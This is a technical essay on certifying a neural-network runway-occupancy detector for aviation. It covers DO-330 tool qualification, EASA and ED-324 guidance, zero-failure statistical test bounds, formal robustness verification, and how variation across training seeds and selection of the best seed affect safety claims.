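DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, explains how to show that a software tool is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Developers need to qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and they do not otherwise verify its output. EASA (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on them without that check.

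DO-178C requires more rigorous qualification for tools whose faults could do more damage. The most demanding requirements apply to tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, since they can insert an error. The training program is such a tool because it outputs the weights. For Level D software, it would need tool qualification level 4, on a scale where level 1 is the strictest. A program that only checks other work, such as the one that counts misses on test images, can fail to detect an error but cannot insert one, and at Level D it needs only level 5. If the developer uses the same counting program for every model, a bug in it could make the fielded model and all its siblings look better than they are.

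To qualify a tool at level 4, a developer writes *tool operational requirements*, which state what the tool must do in the project. The developer must then show, among other things, that these requirements are complete and verifiable, that the installed tool's outputs comply with them, and that the tool's code meets a second, more detailed set of requirements. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance also apply to the tool.

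The siblings can contribute to the check on outputs. An operational requirement for the training program might read: "At least 95% of the models trained on the approved data shall miss no more than one occupied runway in 1,000." This is the 95% claim from the table of five claims, and each sibling is a trial of it. The check on outputs is the closest that the objectives of DO-178C and DO-330 come to what a variance report measures. The report is not process assurance under DO-330 either, because tool quality assurance is a separate task in which a reviewer checks that the work on the tool complied with its plans.

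Meeting this requirement would take a lot of training and testing. Even if every sibling passed, the developer would need 59 of them, compared with the twenty in the assessor's report, to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the procedure's models pass. The developer would also need to test each sibling long enough to be sure that it had passed.

#### How far the comparison with a compiler holds

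A compiler, which turns source code into executable code, is the familiar example of a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software. Like a training program, it turns files that people prepared into one they can hardly read, and a fault in it can introduce an error that nobody wrote. Developers of airborne software usually verify the compiled program instead of qualifying the compiler. The runway developer can do much the same by testing the trained network.

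A compiled program must do what its source code specifies, and any departure is a fault in the compiler. Training is different because labelled images and a training script do not specify one correct set of weights. The training program can work as intended, reducing the error on the training images, and still produce a network that misses one occupied runway in 500. Reviews of the training program's code, which are part of qualification at the stricter levels, can therefore rule out programming mistakes without showing that the resulting network is good enough.

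This is why the operational requirement above had to be statistical. A training program that met the 95% requirement could still produce an unacceptable network one time in twenty, and nobody would accept a compiler that mistranslated programs that often. Qualifying the training program would therefore not show whether the fielded model was acceptable.

Changing only the seed also tests the training program on a narrow range of inputs. People trust a compiler partly because it has handled many different programs, and training twenty models on the same images is closer to compiling one program twenty times. The narrow range matters less if the developer will use the training program only for this job, since DO-330 ties qualification to a stated use.

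#### When the developer needs to qualify it

Whether the training program needs qualification depends on what the developer wants the variance report to show. EASA's guidance requires applicants to document the credit they seek from the training environment (the hardware and software used for training) and to qualify that environment accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that an applicant who wants to claim that training reliably produces a safe model should qualify these tools. They write that EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model that will fly.

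If the runway developer tests the fielded model thoroughly enough to establish the limit of one miss per 1,000, the claim does not depend on the siblings, and the case for qualifying the training program is weak. Citing the siblings to justify a shorter test makes part of the claim depend on the training program's reliability, and EASA expects qualification for that kind of credit. A training program whose variance report replaces part of the testing is therefore subject to the scrutiny that applies to tools whose output nobody has fully checked.

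This reasoning assumes that testing can fully verify a neural network, which is debatable. A long test can put an upper bound on the failure probability under the conditions it samples, but it can't show that the network will never behave strangely in an unusual situation. Reviews and coverage measurements help to rule out such behavior in conventional software, but neither works well on a network's weights. An assessor could reasonably want evidence about the training procedure even after a thorough test. That evidence would support the confidence argument, but it would not justify a shorter test unless the developer could quantify its contribution.

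### Evidence about the process and about the product

The doubtful place of variance reports is part of an older dispute over whether certifiers should examine how developers make software or the software itself. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010), in *On Software Certification*, argue for examining the software. They compare the certification of baby walkers and pacemakers. Under an American standard, testers measure the force needed to tip a walker that has hit an obstacle, and the turning force needed to tip it when a child leans over the side. Regulators are very unlikely to assess the walker manufacturer's development process, but for a pacemaker they use generic standards for the software process. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford conclude that "process-focused certification is never going to give us enough confidence" in a software product.

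Wassyng and colleagues' main positive example is the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, which had Canada's first software-controlled reactor shutdown system. In 1988, the regulator was unsure whether to license the system. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, it required mathematical proofs that the software was correct, and received more than twenty large binders of them. It granted the licence but ordered a redesign to make the software easier to maintain. Licensing the new version went much more smoothly, largely because the company had asked the regulator to comment on the planned deliverables beforehand. The regulator still wanted to understand the development process, but its main job was to evaluate the agreed deliverables.

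A variance report fits neither side completely. It consists of measurements, as Wassyng and colleagues want, but nearly all of them are of models other than the one being certified. Their imaginary baby-walker manufacturer also tests whether its production line is uniform, which resembles a multi-seed study. The manufacturer sells all its walkers, so uniformity protects every child who uses one, but only one of the runway models will fly.

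Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that testing the product also has limits. Testing whether a stationary baby walker tips over would not have shown whether a baby would fall down the stairs in it. Canada eventually banned baby walkers, since even a well-made one might not be safe. The runway network could likewise pass a test of 10,000 approaches that included too few at night. To judge that test, the assessor has to know how the developer chose the approaches and who labelled them, which is evidence about the process.

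Habli and Kelly (2006), in *Process and Product Certification Arguments*, favour combining evidence about the product, which supports the safety claim directly, with evidence about the process, which shows whether the product evidence is trustworthy. In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a similar structure that separates the main argument from the confidence argument. Holloway and Graydon adopted the general idea and found that, with few exceptions, DO-178C's objectives separated "rather cleanly" between the two arguments.

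Combining process and product evidence suits neural networks better than relying on product evidence alone, because so much depends on data that cannot be seen by inspecting the finished network. But some kinds of process evidence are more useful than others. Records of how the team collected and labelled the test images are direct evidence of whether the fielded model's test result is believable. A variance report is only indirect evidence, because it indicates how surprising that result would be for a model trained with this procedure.

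The same disagreement has now reached the rules for machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324, the draft standard for aviation systems that use machine learning, puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the deployed model. The FAA has described six characteristics on which it expects applicants to set requirements:

- how closely the model's output matches the expected output in the development data
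- how the model behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the development data cover the valid range of inputs

None of the six is about how much scores vary between models trained with different seeds. Applicants will also have to provide specific evidence that the deployed system meets the requirements.

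In an early case, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, and chose it partly because the consequences of failure were minor enough for Level D. The company described the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and the test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. The FAA agreed on a method of compliance but did not relax the assurance requirements, even though the network was only one component of a larger piece of software. The account of the training process supplemented the tests of the model and did not replace them.

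### Learning assurance and ED-324

EASA's learning assurance also separates checks on the process from verification of the model. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* has one section on quality and process assurance and others on verifying the learning process and the inference model. In the later guidance for Levels 1 and 2, a variance report best fits the objective to analyse the learning algorithm's stability. Separate objectives require the developer to test the trained model's performance, its compliance with requirements and its stability when inputs vary.

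ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a publication target of June 2026, which EUROCAE has since moved to the end of that year. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA will not initially accept machine learning in software or hardware at Levels A and B either. The runway developer could therefore use ED-324 only if the safety assessment placed the network at Level C or D.

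## Testing the fielded model directly

An assessor with the frozen weights and a set of labelled demands can put an upper bound on the fielded model's failure probability without looking at any sibling. For the runway network, about 3,000 demands are enough if the model misses none of them and the test meets certain conditions.

### The zero-failure bound

If the model fails on a randomly drawn demand with probability p, it handles n independent demands in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.001, the chance of handling 2,995 demands without a failure is slightly less than 5%, and it is lower still for a worse model. A rule that accepts a model only after 2,995 demands without a failure will therefore accept one with p above 0.001 at most 5% of the time. Statisticians describe this as 95% confidence that p is no more than 0.001.

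For any other limit p, the number of demands n must satisfy (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Limit on failure probability | Demands without a miss, 95% confidence | Demands without a miss, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When p is small, n is close to 3/p for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, tabulates the same multiples for users of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Solving the formula for p gives an upper limit on p of 1 − δ^(1/n) after n trials without a failure, where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this limit to evaluate control policies learned by trial and error.

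Even a model with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, would get through the test's 2,995 demands without a miss only 22% of the time. The developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some misses. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 4,742 demands, and a test of 10,000 demands can allow four. In the early five-model trial, only sibling C, with 4 misses, did well enough by that standard to show that its failure rate was below the limit. Sibling B's measured rate of 0.09% was below 0.1%, but its 9 misses are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.16%.

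The developer has to set the number of demands and the allowed misses before starting. Someone who restarts the count after each miss will eventually see 2,995 successes in a row from almost any model. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use bounds that stay valid whenever the tester stops, but these bounds require a moderately larger sample.

Recovering from a failed test is also harder than with conventional software, where a programmer can often find and fix the faulty line. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that a neural network cannot be repaired this way because the meaning of its individual parameters is unknown. Retraining produces a different model, so the test count restarts from zero.

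### What the test has to get right

The demands must represent the conditions of use in the proportions found in use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results according to that ratio.

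The same mistake could make an unsafe runway network look safe. Suppose the network never misses by day but misses 1% of occupied runways at night, and a fifth of its demands in service come at night. Its failure probability is 0.002, twice the limit. If only 2% of the test demands are at night, it has about a 55% chance of passing the 2,995-demand test.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to describe the operating conditions in a structured model, estimate how often each combination occurs, and draw test cases at those rates. This makes the assumption explicit, but the result still depends on how accurate the estimates are. Small omissions can matter too. Ladkin describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular input. Past records would normally contain no use of that mode, so if the input occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there despite its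 good history.

The test demands must also be independent, because even a representative test can contain less information than its size suggests. Approaches recorded at one airport on one day share the same light and weather. If the 2,995 demands came from 30 such days, and the model always passed or failed a whole day's recordings together, the test would count as only 30 demands, and the 95% limit would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Ladkin also warns about software that carries information over from one demand to the next. A network that processes each image separately avoids this problem, but a tracking program that combines its outputs over time might not.

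The test must also detect every failure. If a labeller overlooks an unlit vehicle and marks the runway as empty, the model's failure to report it will count as a correct answer. If the labels reveal only half of the misses, 2,995 demands without a recorded miss support a limit of 0.002 rather than 0.001. The error is particularly likely to stay hidden if the same people labelled the training images.

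Finally, the developer must not have used the test demands to train the model or to choose it over models trained from other seeds, since either would tend to inflate its score.

### Where direct testing stops

The runway limit of one in 1,000 is modest by aviation standards. The most critical aircraft systems are limited to one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that no existing method could demonstrate that complex software meets such a limit.

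Their argument starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their model, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion, the observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

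A strong prior opinion shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who sees only 1,000 hours of operation and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

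Faster computers have made it practical to run large numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. They also explain that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do, and that they had not set a fixed numerical limit, as is commonly thought. Regulators have sometimes set one anyway. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which the 1993 paper cites, did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

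Doubts about the test itself matter more as the claimed failure rate falls. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, while the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong. Long operation without surprises would noticeably reduce that risk, but making the original claim ten times stricter would not.

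Rare conditions are hard to test even at the runway network's modest limit. If one approach in 10,000 takes place in blowing snow, there is a 74% chance that a representative test of 2,995 demands will include none. The bound on the overall failure probability is still valid, because such a rare condition contributes little to that probability. But the network might miss every aircraft in blowing snow. An assessor who wants the limit to apply in snow needs another 2,995 demands in those conditions.

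Someone also has to produce the demands. Airports try to keep runways clear for landing aircraft, so recordings of approaches to occupied runways will be scarce, and staging such approaches takes time and money. At ten approaches a day, a test of 2,995 demands would take ten months and one of 29,956 more than eight years. Simulated images are cheaper, but the assessor needs evidence that the network responds to them as it does to real ones.

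Some methods try to estimate rare failures from fewer tests by using more than the count of misses. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and that developers check their model against it with a tool called RoMA. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to those scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often a score would be high enough to cause an error. The resulting estimate can be far lower than any failure rate the sample could measure directly. Unlike the zero-failure bound, it depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve where there may be no data, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always fit the curve.

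### Proving a property of one network

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. The property to be proved is usually *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same answer to every image that differs from a chosen image by at most ε in any pixel. No test could try all of these images, so a verifier calculates what the network can output over the whole range at once.

One example is a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output is 0.35 − a − b, where a is the larger of 0 and x − y, and b is the larger of 0 and x + y − 1. The network's answer stays the same as long as this output is positive.

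1. Over the full range, x − y is at most 0.2, and so is x + y − 1. The output is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.05, which does not settle the matter.
2. That estimate was too pessimistic, since a and b cannot both reach 0.2 for the same x and y. The verifier splits the range of y at 0.5 and tries again.
3. When y is at most 0.5, a is at most 0.2 and b at most 0.1. When y is at least 0.5, the limits are the other way round. The output is at least 0.05 in both cases, so the property is proved.

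This is called branch and bound. Modern verifiers use tighter estimates and often split on the state of individual neurons, but they still divide a problem until each part is easy. The number of parts can become very large. Exact verification is NP-complete for common types of network, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and may end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

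Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property. An assessor mainly needs soundness. If a sound verifier runs out of time, the property remains unproved, but the network may still have it.

Levy and Perl write that exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Verifiers now attempt much larger networks, though they often check only narrow properties. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the competition.

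Two of the competition's problem sets come close to the runway example. In one, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, along with properties to verify, such as that the estimate stays within an expected range. The other has a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its designers joined the controller to a second network that generates the images, so that a property could refer to the aircraft's position and heading rather than pixels. A proof about the combined network covers a meaningful set of situations, but only for the images the generator produces.

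Robustness is a narrower property than correctness. A network that classifies an image of an occupied runway, and all slight variations of it, as empty is robust around that image but wrong. Nobody has written a mathematical definition of which images show an occupied runway, so a verifier cannot prove that the network always recognises one.

A proof may also fail to describe the program in the aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that proofs apply to a formal description of a product rather than the product itself. Neural network verifiers usually analyse exact arithmetic, while real computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues built networks that behaved well in exact arithmetic but changed their answers on particular hardware, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results. Those networks were deliberately sabotaged.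 In other networks, rounding is mainly a concern when a proof succeeds by a very small margin. Even so, the proof should cover the converted inference model and allow for the aircraft computer's arithmetic.

Proof and testing can be combined in principle. Ray and Thakkar calculate that a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure to establish a failure rate below one in a billion. If a proof covered all inputs except a region that occurs once in 1,000 runs, three million runs inside that region would be enough. They studied ordinary programs with known input frequencies. The saving would be hard to get for a camera network, because the images close to a few hundred test images make up a negligible and unknown share of what the camera will see.

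### How much provable robustness varies with the seed

Le and Cao measured how much local robustness differs between siblings. They used the ten digit-reading networks described earlier, which were trained on the MNIST collection, and trained ten more to decide whether an image of the Martian surface shows frost. All twenty had the same small architecture, and only the seed varied within each group. Training stopped at 84% test accuracy for the frost networks and 99.4% for the digit networks. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images of each collection, with a limit of five minutes per proof. A network's certified robustness is the percentage of those 100 images for which the proof succeeded.

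They also compared each network's result on the first 50 images with its result on the other 50. A correlation near 1 means that networks with many proofs in one half also had many in the other.

| Images | ε | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
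| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

Accuracy also varied little between the frost networks, with a standard deviation of 0.198 points against 0.057 for MNIST, though the stopping rule again kept the figure low. If all ten networks had been equally robust and each proof had succeeded or failed independently, chance would have produced a standard deviation in certified robustness of about 4 or 5 points. The MNIST figures are at least four times that, while most of the frost figures are barely above it.

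This also helps to explain the correlations. Le and Cao conclude that whether a "lucky" seed keeps its advantage on new images depends heavily on the dataset. But where the networks differ little, any advantage is small, and chance in a sample of 50 images easily hides it. Ten networks also give only a rough estimate of a correlation. For the lowest value, 0.311, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8.

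Le and Cao compare these spreads with eleven papers that reported improvements in certified robustness without confidence intervals. The two largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 points. The MNIST spread is clearly greater than both. For frost, the largest spread, 11.8 points, was significantly greater than 8.5 (p = 0.0456) but not than 9.85 (p = 0.171). The significant result is weak because 11.8 was the largest of six spreads and the test did not correct for selecting it.

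The MNIST spread may not be typical. Le and Cao used small networks and ordinary training, whereas developers who need proofs can train networks to be easier to verify. The scores also combine robustness with ease of proof, because a network loses a point whether the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

### Choosing the most robust seed

A developer could train ten models that differ only in their seed, verify them all and field the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao raise this possibility because verification concerns a specific model, not its architecture. They object that it is poor method to treat the seed as a setting to tune after validation. They add that a large gain from changing the seed gives little reason to think a network has learned the real structure of its task, and that the chosen model may not keep its lead on other images.

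None of this affects the proofs. If the verifier is sound and a network has proofs for 90 of the 100 images, those 90 statements are true however the developer chose the network. A high test score may be partly luck, and choosing the highest of ten makes that more likely, but luck cannot lead a sound verifier to prove a false statement. The concern about learning the structure of the task matters more to researchers who claim that a training method produces robust networks than to someone assessing one fielded model, who does not need that claim.

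The developer can no longer justifiably expect 90% on new images. Based on the correlations, if the two halves have similar averages and spreads, a frost network that is 10 points above average on one half at ε = 0.0006 should be only about 3 points above average on the other. An MNIST network would keep nearly all of its 10-point lead. Choosing the best seed would therefore have produced a more robust MNIST network, but might have achieved very little for frost.

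The loss matters because the camera will almost never record an image within ε of one of the 100 that the developer verified. The value of the proofs in service depends on whether similar proofs would succeed for the images it does record, which only a sample can show. The developer can choose the model first and then verify it on fresh images drawn from the conditions in which it will be used. The zero-failure bound applies here too, so 299 successful proofs in a row would give 95% confidence that the model can be verified on at least 99% of such images.

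Testing the fielded model directly takes little compute for networks as small as these. With a five-minute limit on each, 100 proofs take at most 8 hours and 20 minutes on one machine. An assessor who has the fielded weights can ask for these proofs, and the average over siblings is a poor substitute for them when the standard deviation is 28.9 points.

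## How the fielded model was chosen from its siblings

A variance report describes the fielded model well only if that model is exchangeable with its siblings, as it is when the developer draws one of twenty siblings at random. If the developer instead fields the sibling with the fewest misses, the model is no longer exchangeable with the others and may look safer than it is.

### Exchangeability

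Suppose the developer trained twenty siblings and then the fielded model, with failure probabilities L₁ to L₂₁. These probabilities are exchangeable if shuffling their labels would not change the probability that the assessor gives to any list of values. If they are exchangeable, the fielded model is equally likely to hold any rank, so, ties aside, it has a 1 in 21 chance of being the worst of the group, whatever the shape of the seed distribution.

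Exchangeability requires that nothing the assessor knows sets the fielded model apart from the others. It does not require independence, so the models can be exchangeable even though all twenty-one learned from the same images and share any faults that come from those images. An assessor cannot meet the requirement simply by not asking how the fielded model was chosen. Developers usually have a reason for fielding one model rather than another, so an assessor who has not seen the reason cannot assume that the choice was random.

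### How developers arrive at one model

| Origin of the fielded model | What the assessor can infer from the siblings | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw from the batch | The whole seed distribution applies | The draw, dated before anyone saw test scores |
| The first run | The seed distribution applies, unless the developer used that run to choose the settings | Seeds and dates of all earlier experiments |
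| The best of n | The model is probably average or somewhat better, but its winning score is too good | A complete list of runs, the computing bills and the reason for the choice |
| A later run on more data | Roughly how much the seed matters, but not how often this model fails | Versions of the training data and the date of the weights file |
| A run with other settings | Less still, since the spread may also have changed | Configuration files and code versions |

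Developers often adjust their settings while watching the first run, so it may not be equivalent to a run picked at random. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, looked for better ways to train a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used seed 0 throughout, then repeated one finished procedure with seeds 1 to 100. On the main test images, seed 0 had scored 79.85%, which was 0.13 points above the average of the other hundred seeds, whose standard deviation was 0.10 points. On a separate test set, it scored slightly below average. This is what we would expect when people keep the settings that suit one seed on one test set, but the evidence is weak, because about one seed in ten would score at least 0.13 points above average by chance.

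More training data may improve the average model or introduce labelling mistakes, and results from the old siblings cannot show which. It is also hard to judge a change in settings from one run. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compared rules for choosing settings on two image collections. When a new rule and ordinary validation selected different settings, the better choice varied across five matched seeds in 10 of 12 cases for one version of the rule and 11 of 14 for another.

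Training settings can also change how much accuracy varies between runs. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold.

If the developer fielded the best of n siblings, it matters which score they used to choose it. A runway network can usually avoid false alarms by reporting fewer vehicles, so the sibling with the fewest false alarms may miss more occupied runways than the average sibling.

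Developers can also choose within a run, because training programs save the weights at intervals and the best-scoring version may not be the last. Wightman and colleagues always used the final version in their seed study, because picking the best one would have an effect similar to picking a seed. If the fielded model is the best-scoring version of its run, a report on twenty siblings describes it only if the developer also used the best-scoring version of each sibling.

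Reveron-Fonseca (2026) kept records that would settle most of these questions in *Memory or a Clock?*, a study that trained small agents to find objects on simulated maps. A written plan fixed the seeds before training, and a journal stored the plan's hash, a short code that changes if the file does. The software would not run if the plan had been altered, and it kept failed runs listed until someone repeated them with the same seed. Reveron-Fonseca set aside a sealed group of test maps and opened it once, after committing the analysis. Similar records for the runway network would let an assessor count the siblings and see when the developer first saw each score.

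### The best of twenty

Suppose all twenty siblings truly miss 0.2% of demands, twice the runway limit, and the developer tests each on 20,000 demands. If misses are independent, each sibling should miss about 40, with a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 6.3. The lowest of twenty draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the best sibling will miss about 40 − 1.87 × 6.3 ≈ 28, or 0.14%, even though its true miss rate is the same as the others'.

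A fresh test set corrects this. If the developer chooses the sibling first and then tests it on 20,000 new demands, the expected number of misses is 40 again, because luck in the first test has no effect on the second. The developer should not pool the two results, since 68 misses in 40,000 would give 0.17%, still too low. If new demands are scarce, the developer can set aside half of the original ones before choosing. Either way, the fresh demands can be used only once, because a developer who dislikes the result and moves on to the runner-up is using them to select a model.

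Selection also weakens the zero-failure test. A model just over the limit of 0.001 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a miss. If the developer tests twenty such siblings and their misses are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A developer without fresh demands can compensate by dividing the 5% by twenty, so that each sibling has at most a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. This raises the requirement from 2,995 demands without a miss to 5,989. The correction works even if the siblings' misses are related, but the developer must count every sibling tested, including any left out of the report.

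### Separating test noise from real spread

When siblings truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the twenty miss counts had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 6.3. Variances from independent sources add, so the variance from real differences would be 8² − 6.3² ≈ 24, a standard deviation of about 4.9 misses. Real differences would then make up 24/64, or three-eighths, of the observed variance, and the best sibling should keep about three-eighths of its lead. It would have about 25 misses in the first test and 34 in a fresh one.

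Twenty siblings give only a rough estimate. Even if all were equally good, the standard deviation of their counts would fall between about 4.3 and 8.3 in 95% of studies, so a value of 8 does not prove that they differ. The subtraction can also give a negative result, which Reveron-Fonseca reports as zero.

The noise figure of 6.3 is too high if siblings tend to miss the same demands. An approach that every sibling misses raises all their counts equally and adds nothing to the spread. Jordan derived a correction that allows for this. Let n be the number of demands, V the observed variance of the miss rate across siblings, and εᵢ the share of siblings that miss demand i. The estimate of the real variance is

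n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all demands. Jordan had thousands of runs. With only twenty, each term in the sum also needs a factor of 20/19.

Suppose every sibling misses the same 20 demands, and half of them miss each of another 40. The average is still 40 misses, but the standard deviation of the test noise is only about 3.2. The best of twenty equally good siblings would show about 34 misses instead of 28.

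Jordan also found a simple formula for the variance in test error between runs on two-class problems. The variance is about half the average error rate divided by the number of test examples, provided that the share of runs choosing a class matches how often that class is correct and that real differences between runs are negligible. Independent errors would produce twice this variance if all test examples were equally hard. The formula closely matched the spread on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10. For an error rate of 0.2% and 20,000 demands, it gives a standard deviation of 4.5 errors. It covers errors on both classes, so it is only a rough guide to the number of misses on occupied runways.

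Some systems add noise of their own. Reveron-Fonseca's agents chose their actions partly at random, so the same weights could succeed on a map once and fail the next time. The study trained two designs with 30 seeds each, tested every agent three more times, and separated four sources of variance:

- real differences between seeds
- maps that are harder for every agent
- maps that are harder for some seeds than for others
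- chance in repeated attempts by the same agent on the same map

More maps and more attempts reduce the noise in a score, but only more seeds reduce the uncertainty from real differences between seeds. About ten pairs of seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would have required about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from chance in the repeated attempts. Reducing a score to a verdict discards information, so an assessor should ask for each sibling's miss count, not just the number of siblings that passed.

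All siblings should also be tested on the same problems. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of language models that learn from their own answers, tested one seed on a full set of problems and two others on a sample of 175. With one method, the first seed learned more problems than it lost, while the other two lost more than they learned. This contrast remained when the first seed was rescored on the same 175 problems, so the difference in test sets did not cause it.

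Training siblings of a large language model is often too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few saved versions of a single run. This takes little compute and shows whether a score has settled, but it gives no evidence about other seeds.

### Whether a good seed stays good

The early seed scans did not settle whether high-scoring seeds produce better models. Besides the 10,000 short runs on CIFAR-10, Picard trained 500 networks for twice as long. These 500 networks averaged 90.70% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points and a range from 90.14% to 91.41%. The spread did not narrow after training converged. Picard also fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds were 0.4 to 0.5 points apart.

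Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but could not establish this because he scored each network on only one test set. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, chance alone would give a network with 90% accuracy a standard deviation of 0.30 points if its errors were independent and all images were equally hard. That is more than the standard deviation of 0.23 points Picard observed across 10,000 seeds.

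Wightman and colleagues also tested their 100 seeds on a second test set. A different seed did best on each set, and the one that stood out on the second was only average on the first.

Jordan studied the question on a much larger scale, with 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths. He split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and compared each network's accuracy on both. After 64 passes through the training data, the quarter of networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, and the top network on the first half did not beat it. After only 4 passes, the networks that did best on the first half kept much of their lead on the second, and the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across networks was 0.52 points.

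The two sizes of BERT also behaved differently when Jordan fine-tuned each 1,000 times. For the smaller model, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger model, whose training was unstable, runs that scored well on validation tended to score well on the test set too. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on photographs like those used in training and 0.257 points on sketches.

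Later studies found more cases in which the seed makes a real difference. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) trained models to interpret sentences and tested them on new combinations of familiar parts. Ten seeds of one model scored between 54% and 73% on these combinations, and some seeds were consistently better across different conditions. Ordinary validation data would have been almost no help in identifying the better seeds, because nearly all the models scored above 99% on it.

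Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained an image generator 25 times, each with a different seed, and had each network produce ten sets of images. They scored the sets by FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The standard deviation was 0.44 between seeds, about three times the 0.14 between sets from the same network. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs of a language model was about twice the sampling noise.

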